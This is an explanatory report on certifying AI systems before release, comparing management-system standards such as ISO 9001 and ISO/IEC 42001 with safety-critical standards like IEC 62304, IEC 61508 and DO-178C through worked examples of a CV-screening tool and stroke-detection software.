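# Certifying AI systems before release, and which quality standards suit which levels of risk

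## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. Electrical goods, factories and welders all go through some version of it. Certifying an AI system before release would mean that an independent body checks the system, or the organisation that makes it, against stated requirements before the system may be sold or used. People who build, buy and regulate AI disagree about whether the law should require this, and about which standard would make a certificate worth having.

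The vocabulary of certification predates the debate about AI and comes mostly from trade in ordinary goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain a glossary of these terms, ISO/IEC 17000. The edition from the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2020), defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether in a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it may be detailed or general. A developer can therefore legitimately pass an assessment even if the requirements are weak.

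### Four systems and how much can go wrong

This report uses four examples throughout. An office text summariser condenses reports and meeting notes. A CV-screening tool ranks job applicants for a recruiter. A hospital program checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a doctor when it finds them. The fourth example is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, which other companies can build into their own products.

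AI systems differ most obviously in risk, which combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into two stages, identifying the possible sources of harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each. In the simplest version, if a failure has probability *p* on each use and does harm *h*, the expected harm over *n* uses is *n* × *p* × *h*.

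Suppose the summariser gets a figure wrong in one of every twenty summaries, and each error wastes ten minutes of someone's time. A million summaries would then waste about 8,300 hours. Suppose also that the stroke software misses one treatable stroke in every thousand scans. Over a hundred thousand scans, a hundred patients would be treated late or not at all. Multiplication gives us these totals, but we can't rank them without first deciding how many wasted hours equal one disabled patient.

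The risk levels in this report depend on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. A medium-risk system is one whose errors can disadvantage people but can usually be found and corrected. A high-risk system is one whose failure can kill, seriously injure or cause lasting harm that is hard to reverse. Neither definition includes the likelihood of failure, because it is usually unknown before an assessment.

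The stroke software is high-risk on this definition because brain tissue that dies during a delay cannot be restored. The CV tool is medium-risk because an employer who keeps the rankings can compare how the tool treated different groups, find a skew and reconsider the people it passed over. The word "usually" matters here, since an applicant who never hears back cannot know that software was the reason, and the error is found only if somebody looks for it. The summariser falls below both levels as long as its readers have the original text, but an official using it to condense asylum files would raise its risk level.

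The frontier model has no fixed place on the scale. The same model could be used in both the summariser and a medical product, and its maker cannot list every use in advance. Some dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, come from the model's own abilities, regardless of the product.

The EU AI Act uses the same words differently. Irigoyen and colleagues give its four classes as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Hiring tools and medical diagnostics are both in the high class, so the CV tool is medium-risk in the sense above but high-risk under the Act. In this report, "listed high-risk system" means a system that the Act classes as high-risk, however much harm it can actually do.

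*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives a practical example of this mismatch. It assesses software that reads emotions from faces for an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's expression. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, but the paper rates the risk to reliability and fairness in this particular use as medium. That seems about right, since an error may send the plot in the wrong direction.

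Other governments classify risk differently. Irigoyen and colleagues cite a 2024 US memorandum to federal agencies, since replaced, that labelled employment decisions "rights-impacting" and diagnostics "safety-impacting". That split is close to the one between medium and high risk here. Canada's federal government scores its automated decisions with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. It requires basic documentation at the lowest of four levels, and outside peer review and yearly re-certification at the highest.

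### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

An assessor can check whether a system meets its requirements in several ways. Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the blood test as an example. For the stroke software, a laboratory would run the program on scans with known diagnoses and count the strokes it missed. Inspection means examining the thing itself and deciding whether it conforms, sometimes using professional judgement where the requirement is general. ISO's example is the regular check of a fire extinguisher. An inspector at a hospital might confirm that the stroke program is the right version and that its alerts reach the doctor on duty.

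An auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Auditors often examine organisations, though SIST's definition also covers products and services. An auditor at the stroke software's maker could read the complaints file and trace what engineers did about each reported miss.

Unlike these three, certification is the statement issued at the end of the process. Before it is issued, someone chooses what to examine, someone examines it, and someone reviews whether the work was adequate and decides whether it demonstrates conformity. The statement's scope is the range of objects and characteristics it covers. Afterwards, the certifier may repeat some of the checks to keep the statement valid, which the glossary calls surveillance, or suspend the statement for a time. Scope and surveillance matter for AI because a developer can replace the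 model inside a product overnight, and a statement about last month's version may not cover this month's.

Even a numerical test result needs a rule for deciding whether it is a pass. Suppose the stroke program must find at least 90% of strokes, and a laboratory tests it on 200 scans that each show one. It finds 184, or 92%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. PJLA, an accreditation body for laboratories, explains in *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) that when a customer wants a pass-or-fail answer, the laboratory must apply a defined decision rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account, so whether this program passes depends on how strict the rule is.

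### Who does the checking, and who gives permission

The glossary sorts assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the maker of a system checks its own work. A second party, such as an employer trying out the CV tool before buying it, has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user interest. The glossary lists regulators as an example of second parties because they represent the interests of consumers and the public.

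Under SIST's text, an outside consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority. A fee alone does not amount to control, so certifiers can count as independent even though the companies they certify normally pay them. The glossary treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate quality. A certifier that hopes for repeat business may find it easier to be independent than impartial.

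In ISO's terms, a final statement issued by the maker is a declaration, and only a third party's statement is a certification. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction, although many people use the term, including Autischer and colleagues for their art installation. They rebuilt the emotion-reading model, worked through a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, fixed the problems they found and then assessed the result themselves. This improved the software, but no independent body confirmed their assessment.

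A government licence, unlike any of these, is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A certificate is a statement that something meets a standard, and according to the glossary it provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A company may sell an uncertified summariser unless a law forbids it. A licensing authority can also consider matters outside any standard, such as whether the public benefit justifies the danger.

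Certification and licensing overlap when a law makes a certificate a condition of sale. Similarly, a driving examiner finds that a learner meets the requirements, and the licence makes it lawful to drive. If a legislature hands the examining to private certifiers and makes their findings decisive, those certifiers hold something close to a licensing power, even though each certificate is formally a finding about whether a system meets the requirements.

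### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Independent inspection and certification bodies and testing laboratories, such as SGS and Underwriters Laboratories, do that work (ISO, 1999). A buyer then has to trust the certifier, and accreditation supports that trust. An accreditation body examines a certifier or laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The accreditation body's own authority may come from government, contracts or acceptance in the market.

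Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is at the top of this system. It took over from two predecessors, one of which had dealt with laboratories, on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Its members accept each other's accreditations under an arrangement it runs, so a certificate from one country counts in another. It has not yet introduced its common mark, for which Global ACI's *Newsletter* for November 2026 gives a target date of 1 May 2027.

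This chain of accreditation and certification already covers AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the American accounting and advisory firm Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify other organisations against this standard. An accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent, and the certifier checks the organisation. The accreditation body does not ordinarily test anyone's AI system.

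Competence to examine one kind of object does not carry over to another, so certifiers and laboratories follow different rules depending on what they examine. European Accreditation's *IAF ILAC recognition* lists the main ones, and PJLA adds the rule for certifying people. Applied to the CV tool, they would work like this:

| What the assessor examines | Rules for the assessor | What the result could be for the CV tool |
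|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A certificate that the maker runs its AI work as a standard requires |
| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate that one version of the tool meets stated limits on error |
| Characteristics measured in a laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A test report with error rates for different groups of applicants |
| An item or installation, by inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | A finding about the tool as one employer has set it up |
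| A person | ISO/IEC 17024 | A certificate that a recruiter is competent to oversee the tool |

These numbers are easy to confuse with the numbers on certificates. ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* distinguishes management-system standards, which are for organisations in general, from the 17000 series, which sets rules for assessors. A developer can hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 or to the general quality standard ISO 9001, but would not hold one to ISO/IEC 17021-1, because that standard applies to the certifier.

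The standards for assessors are changing too. New editions of those for inspection and for certifying people were on sale by April 2026, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026). European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the standard for certifying people now includes requirements for certifiers that use AI in their own work. The standard for product certifiers, which would govern a certificate for an AI tool, dates from 2012. Its replacement reached a final draft in 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took public comments on it until 28 October.

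### A certificate for the maker and a certificate for the tool

Suppose the CV tool's maker advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An employer learns from it that an auditor visited the company and found a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and a procedure for assessing risks. That is useful, but the employer does not learn how often the tool ranks a qualified applicant below a weaker one, or whether it does so more often to women or older people.

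A product certifier would examine the tool itself. The certificate might cover version 4.2, for ranking English-language applications to office jobs, and record that the tool shortlisted equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other on 20,000 test applications. (The figures are invented.) This is much closer to what an employer or an applicant wants to know, but it goes out of date sooner because version 4.3 may behave differently. Version 4.2 may also behave differently on applications from nurses, which the certificate doesn't cover. The maker's certificate at least gives some reason to expect that somebody will check the next version before its release.

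Companies have an obvious interest in letting readers confuse certification of how an organisation manages AI with certification of its products. When G-P (2026), which sells software for employing people across borders, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the headline included the phrase "Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment". Readers could easily take that as a verdict on the software's decisions. Lagonsin (2026) was more careful in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, an article about a South Korean maker of biometric door readers, and explained that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. Even so, the certificate's scope named product lines. An auditor had looked at the policies, risk controls and oversight behind those products, but such an audit doesn't measure how often a door reader admits the wrong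 person.

A check of documents can miss faults in how software behaves, as a small example from Autischer and colleagues suggests. Their first pass through the questionnaire showed that the data for the emotion-reading model held too little information about race and age to judge fairness. When they then tested the software, they found further problems, including inconsistent performance. This is a single case, and they were assessing their own work, but it is plausible that testing would reveal problems the questionnaire had not.

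Certifying the tool is harder in one respect, because somebody must first define what counts as good enough, including whether the threshold is two percentage points or five and whose applications it is measured on. Autischer and colleagues note that certifiers lack objective criteria without suitable standards, and that the European standards meant to supply them for the AI Act were still incomplete. Standards for the organisation are further along, partly because their writers can ask a company to set its own targets and manage towards them, and need not agree on a number for every kind of tool.

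## What do ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates show?

ISO 9001 is the world's most widely held management-system standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates covering more than 2.3 million sites, over twice as many certificates as the second-placed environmental standard has. An AI developer looking for a recognised quality certificate would probably start with ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001, the newer standard for managing AI, has the same structure and many of the same strengths and gaps.

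### ISO 9001, clause by clause

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They are generic, so a bakery and a maker of hospital software follow the same text. Suppose the company behind the CV tool has 100 employees and wants a certificate.

Clause 4, on context, requires the company to work out which circumstances affect the quality of its work, who has a stake in that work, and which of their requirements it will address. The company also sets the scope of its quality system. It may treat one of the standard's requirements as inapplicable if it gives a reason and the omission doesn't affect its ability to deliver products that conform. Clause 5, on leadership, makes top managers responsible for a quality policy and for whether the system works. Clause 6, on planning, covers risks, opportunities and measurable quality objectives. Clause 7, on support, covers staff, equipment, training and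 records.

Clause 8, on operation, is the longest and deals most directly with the product. The company must establish what customers and the law require of the tool, control its design, monitor suppliers, complete its planned checks before releasing a version, and deal with any faulty version. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires measurement, customer feedback, internal audits and regular management reviews. Clause 10, on improvement, requires the company to correct problems, look for their causes and act to prevent them from recurring. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the current edition, presents the whole sequence as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting.

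Under ISO's definitions, a company sets its own quality objectives in line with its own policy, so it largely decides how good its product should be. The maker of the text summariser could aim for no more than one wrong figure in twenty summaries, meet that target every month and pass every audit. ISO describes the requirements as complementary to those for products, and no clause contains a threshold for product safety.

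The company must consistently meet customer and legal requirements, so outside limits come from customers and the law. This works well where a contract or regulation gives a number, such as the maximum temperature of a heater's casing. But discrimination law usually doesn't give the CV tool's engineers an error rate to aim for.

The 2026 edition doesn't change this. ISO published it on 16 September, and DNV, a certifier, considers the changes moderate and less extensive than those of 2015. *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American standards institute ANSI, advises certified organisations not to expect a complete overhaul. Top managers must now promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, and companies must consider risks separately from opportunities. The rules on planning changes are firmer, but they concern changes to the quality system. Retraining the CV tool's model is a change to the product,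 which other clauses already covered. Certificates to the 2015 edition remain valid until 30 September 2029.

### Twelve auditor-days in three years

Certification starts with a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second, which normally takes longer, the auditor interviews staff and checks records to see whether people work as the documents describe. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit before it expires.

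The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two bodies that merged into Global ACI, set rules for how long these audits should take. Its *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) gives seven auditor-days for the initial audit of an organisation with 86 to 125 people. A day is normally eight hours, and planning and report writing may take up to a fifth of the total time. Surveillance takes about a third of the initial audit time each year, and renewal takes about two-thirds.

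For the CV tool's maker, with IAF's rounding to the nearest half-day, that means:

- 7 days for the initial audit
- 2.5 days for each of two surveillance audits, which brings the total to 12
- 4.5 days for the renewal audit

The certifier may cut these times by up to 30%, which would reduce the initial audit to about five days. It might well do so for a company whose software rejects job applicants. IAF sorts businesses mainly by whether a failure could injure someone or make them ill, so this company would probably count as low-risk, alongside publishing and office services. The stroke software's maker would count as high-risk and get more time than the table shows.

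A hundred employees work roughly 22,000 days a year in total, so an auditor sees only a small sample of what they do. Suppose they closed 2,000 complaints last year and mishandled 40 of them (2%). An auditor who checks 20 complaints at random has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the mishandled ones (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Good auditors don't choose purely at random, and they would quickly notice a complaints process that didn't work at all, but they could easily miss an occasional failure.

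Certifiers may also shorten the audit before the 30% limit applies, by counting fewer people when many of them do repetitive work. European Accreditation's *Question 37.11 Audit time determination* describes a client with 240 staff whose certifier based the calculation on 98 because 140 factory workers did repetitive jobs. Under IAF's table, that change alone cuts the initial audit from nine days to seven.

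For AI companies, how an audit treats suppliers may matter more than how many days it lasts. The certifier has to check how a client controls the work it buys in, but IAF's rules for quality audits don't require the certifier to audit the supplier's own management system. If the CV tool runs on another company's frontier model, the auditor can ask how the tool's maker chose that model and how it monitors it. The auditor doesn't have to look further up the supply chain, even if the model causes the tool's worst errors.

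### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its main clauses have the same numbers and titles as those of ISO 9001, so a company can run one management system for both. Most of the additions are in the planning clause and Annex A, as seen in CEN's *Information technology*, which reproduces the text as a draft European standard.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must first set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses each risk's possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood. This goes further than ISO 9001, which concentrates on the customer. The maker of the CV tool, for example, must consider how a wrong rejection would affect an applicant, even though the applicant is not its customer.

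The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process for identifying and dealing with effects on people and society. The organization can use the results in its risk assessment. For the CV tool, the impact assessment might describe which groups apply through the tool, what they lose if it ranks them too low, and whether they can challenge the ranking.

To reduce the risks it has found, the company chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, covering matters such as data, testing, suppliers and information for users. Here too, the company decides much of the content. One control calls for documented ways of verifying and validating an AI system, but the company sets the criteria. In the standard's definition of data quality, as given by CEN, data are good if they meet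 the organisation's own requirements for the context. The definition of a control comes with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A company need not adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It compares the controls it has chosen with that list to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and explains why the company included some and left others out. The company can justify leaving out a control by showing that its own risk assessment found it unnecessary.

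That flexibility is sensible for a firm that buys a finished AI product and has no training data to manage. It also gives a developer a lot of influence over the standard it must meet. The developer sets the risk criteria, uses them to assess the risks, and relies on that assessment to justify leaving out a control. Its managers then formally accept the remaining risk, even if most of it falls on job applicants. An auditor can object to a justification that is weak or contradicts the risk assessment, but has no externally set error rate to hold the developer to.

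### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

Auditors need some understanding of AI to judge any of this. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers must look for when they choose them. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work connected with AI
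- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years

Together, the members of the audit team must know all the Annex A controls and understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. If an incident has seriously harmed someone, they must also be able to trace it to the part of the management system that failed. This is a reasonable minimum, though a year of work related to AI may not prepare someone to challenge a specialist's choice of fairness test. Experienced auditors are also scarce. Until the end of 2027, certifiers may choose team leaders who have taken part in three information-security audits instead of three AI audits.

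To stay independent, a certifier may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. It also may not outsource the certification work. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

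An auditor may therefore see the CV tool's code and data, but the purpose is to assess the management system. ISO requires the certificate to carry a notice that it doesn't authorise labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. An employer thinking of buying the tool can ask for that document and see which controls the maker left out.

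### Which AI companies hold certificates

There seems to be no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of holders below 500 in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 for mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no consolidated official count. Both companies have a commercial interest in the standard, and ISMS.online uses early adoption as a selling point. Even so, by either estimate there are thousands of ISO 9001 certificates for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

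Some large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers can use AI models. Its first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. This means the auditor saw no failure to meet the standard, but the models could still have given any number of wrong answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. IBM's certificate covers only its Granite models, which is a narrower scope than people assume, according to Explore Agentic's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

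The closest match to the CV tool's maker is a much smaller business, Dynascale, a technology group that makes AI and workforce-management systems for industries from hospitality to shipping. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale obtained certificates for AI management and information security after a combined audit in which the auditors raised no non-conformances. This is good evidence that Dynascale has organised its AI work as the standards require, but it does not show how accurate its products are.

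### How a biased tool could pass both audits

Suppose the CV tool's maker goes through both audits. In its main test, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of the men and 500 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 300 men and 300 women, all of them qualified. The company finds that both shortlisting rates are 30% and records that the tool treats men and women equally.

The tool has rejected 100 of the 400 qualified men (25%) and 200 of the 500 qualified women (40%). The company missed this difference because its test compared all the applicants and did not compare the qualified ones separately. Neither standard specifically requires that second comparison, which takes more work because someone has to judge who is qualified without relying on the tool.

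Several requirements could still bring the problem to light:

| Requirement | How it might reveal the problem | How the company could comply and still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001: meet legal requirements | The company identifies discrimination law as relevant | It takes equal shortlisting rates as evidence that it complies |
| ISO 9001: monitor customer satisfaction | Employers complain about the shortlists | Employers like the people they see and never look at the rest |
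| ISO/IEC 42001: assess AI risks | Unfair rejection appears as a risk to individuals | The company rates it unlikely because the tool passed the test |
| ISO/IEC 42001: control data quality | Staff find that past hiring decisions favoured men | The data meet the company's own rules, which cover only missing and duplicate entries |
| Both: take corrective action | A complaint leads engineers to the cause | Rejected women don't know that software ranked them, so nobody complains |

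The risk assessment probably offers the best chance of catching the fault. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a method that can produce valid results, and the audit team must know something about bias. A good auditor might ask whether equal shortlisting rates are a valid sign of fairness, and whether the company has looked at qualified applicants alone. If the company has no answer, the auditor could record a nonconformity and require the company to correct the method.

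But another competent auditor might spend that afternoon on security incidents or staff training. The company might also be able to defend its test, because experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use, and comparing overall selection rates is a common choice. ISO bars the certifier from recommending specific solutions to its client, so the auditor can question the test but can't tell the company which one to use. The company could reasonably pass even if everyone did their job honestly.

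### The case for certifying the maker

The commercial argument for certification is that outsiders want some assurance about how companies handle AI. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), by Bureau Veritas, which sells these audits, cites growing expectations among customers, regulators and investors. A more substantial argument is that products go wrong after release however carefully they are tested, and what happens next depends on how the maker runs its work. This argument holds even if the audit misses some faults.

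Suppose an employer using the biased CV tool reviews its old applications six months later and discovers the gap. The maker needs to know which version ranked those applicants, what data went into it, who approved its release and which other employers use it. A company that follows ISO 9001 should have these records. It must also look for the cause, consider whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and check that its correction worked. At the next surveillance audit, an independent auditor can ask to see the results. A company without such a system might fix the problem for the employer who complained and leave the same version running everywhere else.

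Product checks also depend on this kind of discipline. A laboratory's test of one heater applies to the next ten thousand only if the factory makes them all the same way. Every copy of a software version is the same, but the laboratory still needs to know that the version it tested is the one on sale, and that the maker won't change it without another check. This is one reason regulated industries tend to build on quality management, with their own standards such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. European standards writers have taken a similar approach with EN 18286, a quality-management standard for the EU AI Act.

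This seems to me a good argument for having a management system, and a weaker one for treating its certificate as enough.

 

Corrective action starts only when somebody notices a fault, and in this example the employer found it by chance after six months of unfair rejections. How much better certified companies perform is an empirical question, which researchers have studied for ISO 9001.

Certifiers can make the audit of AI management part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products (ISO, 2025). The product certifier could then rely on the ISO/IEC 42001 audit to cover the maker's records and its handling of complaints and changes. It could spend its time on the test the maker left out, comparing how often the tool rejects qualified men and qualified women. Somebody would first have to decide how large a difference to allow.

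## What do standards for safety-critical products add?

ISO 9001 largely lets a company decide how good its product should be. Industries in which a faulty product can kill have their own standards, which base their requirements on the harm a failure could do. The worse the harm, the more work the maker must do, and the more of that work must be checked by someone who didn't do it. These standards rarely set an error rate for the product, so they don't fully determine how good it must be, but they give the maker less freedom to decide how carefully to work.

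### Medical devices

The stroke software would count as a medical device, so its maker would normally follow ISO 13485, the industry's quality-management standard. ISO 13485 shares much with ISO 9001, including rules on records, design control, suppliers and corrective action. But it drops two of ISO 9001's central ideas, customer satisfaction and continual improvement.

Quality Digest explained the reasons in 2004, soon after an earlier edition came out. The responsible ISO committee thought customer satisfaction too subjective for medical devices, because customers don't always put safety ahead of price, convenience or availability. Radiologists might well prefer a version of the stroke software that rarely raises a false alarm, even if it misses strokes that they never hear about. Under ISO 13485, the maker collects feedback and checks whether it has met its customers' requirements, rather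 than whether they are satisfied.

Continual improvement can make a device less safe if a well-meant change goes wrong. According to Quality Magazine, ISO 13485 therefore requires a company to keep its quality system effective, and the company may limit improvements to areas that pose no significant risk to the product. A developer of office software can adjust its model every week and watch the results, but the stroke software's maker has to validate a new alert threshold before hospitals use it. Validation protects patients from careless updates, but it also delays updates that would catch more strokes.

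ISO 13485 requires risk management, and a companion standard, ISO 14971, describes how to do it. The maker identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and checks that its measures work. After release, the maker keeps watching for new risks. ISO 14971 ranks a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings. To reduce the risk of a missed stroke, the maker might first make the program more sensitive, then require a doctor to read every scan within an hour, whether or not the program flags it, and only then add a warning that nobody has tested the program on children.

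Under ISO 14971, the maker sets the criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. However, the maker must base those criteria on regulations and accepted practice, and a regulator can reject them.

IEC 62304 deals with the software itself. It has three safety classes:

- Class A, if a failure could not injure anyone
- Class B, if it could cause an injury that is not serious
- Class C, if it could kill or seriously injure someone

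The stroke software would probably be in class C, where the maker must produce a detailed design for each software unit and check each one. For class A software, the maker can skip most of that. The class depends on the risk analysis under ISO 14971, so a maker who underestimates the harm will also do too little engineering.

IEC 62304 also has rules for "software of unknown provenance", which is software that the maker took from elsewhere and cannot trace back through its development. A frontier model inside a medical product would almost certainly qualify. The maker has to state what it needs the component to do and, for the higher classes, review the supplier's list of known faults. This review works for a database with a public bug list, but nobody could list every question a frontier model gets wrong.

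### How the required rigour rises with the harm

IEC 61508, the most general standard of this kind, covers electrical and computer-based systems that keep people safe, from emergency shut-down valves to railway signals. Several industries have their own versions. The standard is about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. An overview by the IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

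Each such function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the function to the risk society tolerates. In the IEC's example, an accident would kill one person every ten years without a safety function, and a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to one death every 800 years. This factor corresponds to SIL 1, which covers factors between 10 and 100, and each higher level requires ten times the reduction.

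For functions that operate continuously or very often, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table uses the limits in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* and converts them into years of non-stop operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
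| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These numbers work much better for hardware than for software, though they look like the error limits missing from ISO 9001. Engineers can estimate from past failures how soon a sensor will wear out. Software instead fails because somebody made a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. The IEC calls this a systematic failure and gives the growing importance of such failures as its reason for having integrity levels. At higher levels, the standard calls for stricter methods of specifying, writing and checking software. Developers don't have to show by measurement that the code fails less than once in 11,400 years, which ordinary testing could hardly do.

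Many dangerous mistakes are made before anyone writes code. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was a faulty specification in 44% of them, against 15% for design and implementation. Another 20% came from changes made after the system was running. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking code against a specification misses a large source of danger.

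Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity of the injuries, from 1 to 3
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from 1 to 4
- controllability, from 1 (drivers can easily avoid the harm) to 3 (they usually can't)

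The standard gives the result in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A steering failure at motorway speed would get 3, 4 and 3, so it is ASIL D. The crash would be just as bad if the same failure could occur only in a rare driving situation, but the exposure rating would fall to 2 and the failure would be ASIL B.

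Aviation has the most explicit version. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, has levels from A to E, and here A is the strictest. A separate safety assessment determines the level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, the person who checks a piece of work must not be its author, which the standard calls independence. The counts below come from Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*

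| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some of those on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, gives the same totals but counts three more objectives with independence at each level from A to D. On either count, moving from B to A adds only two objectives but twelve more independent checks, so most of the extra rigour at level A comes from having a second person check the work. The number of objectives rises most from D to C. At level D, the developer mainly has to show that the finished program does what its requirements state. From level C upwards, the developer must also justify the detailed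 design and the source code.

Under DO-178C, a colleague can do the independent check instead of an outside certifier, as long as the records show who wrote the item and who verified it. The aviation authority's role is additional to this check. *AMC 20-115D*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accepts DO-178C as a way to comply with the agency's software rules. A developer that uses the standard should meet every objective for the software's level.

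Software developed to DO-178C can also inherit mistakes from the requirements for the wider system. In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit argument that meeting its objectives makes software safe. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on those system requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a developer can meet all 71 objectives and still produce software that does the wrong thing.

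These scales are of little use for the CV tool. A wrongly rejected applicant suffers no physical injury, so the tool would get the lowest level or no level at all. The amount of work could still be matched to the harm, but somebody would have to write a scale that treats missing out on a job as a harm.

### Why machine learning fits these standards badly

Conventional safety software starts from a specification. Engineers break it down into smaller requirements, write code for each, and link every requirement to its code and tests. These links run in both directions, so a reviewer can find out why a particular line of code exists. For the pressure valve, the line that compares the pressure with 2.6 bar can be traced to a requirement that one person wrote and another approved.

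No such sentence exists for most of what the stroke software does. Its maker can specify that the program must find 90% of strokes and alert a doctor within three minutes. It can't specify what every stroke looks like in every scan, so the program instead learns from thousands of scans that doctors have labelled. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has listed the consequences for aviation, which their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises: people cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model or trace its low-level details to the functions it should perform.

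The training examples serve as part of the specification. If the training scans include few young patients, the program in effect has a gap in its requirements, but nobody will find it in the requirements document, and it may not be in the code either. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that a machine-learning system's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. Somebody has to examine how the developer chose and labelled the scans, and the older software standards have no real equivalent for this work.

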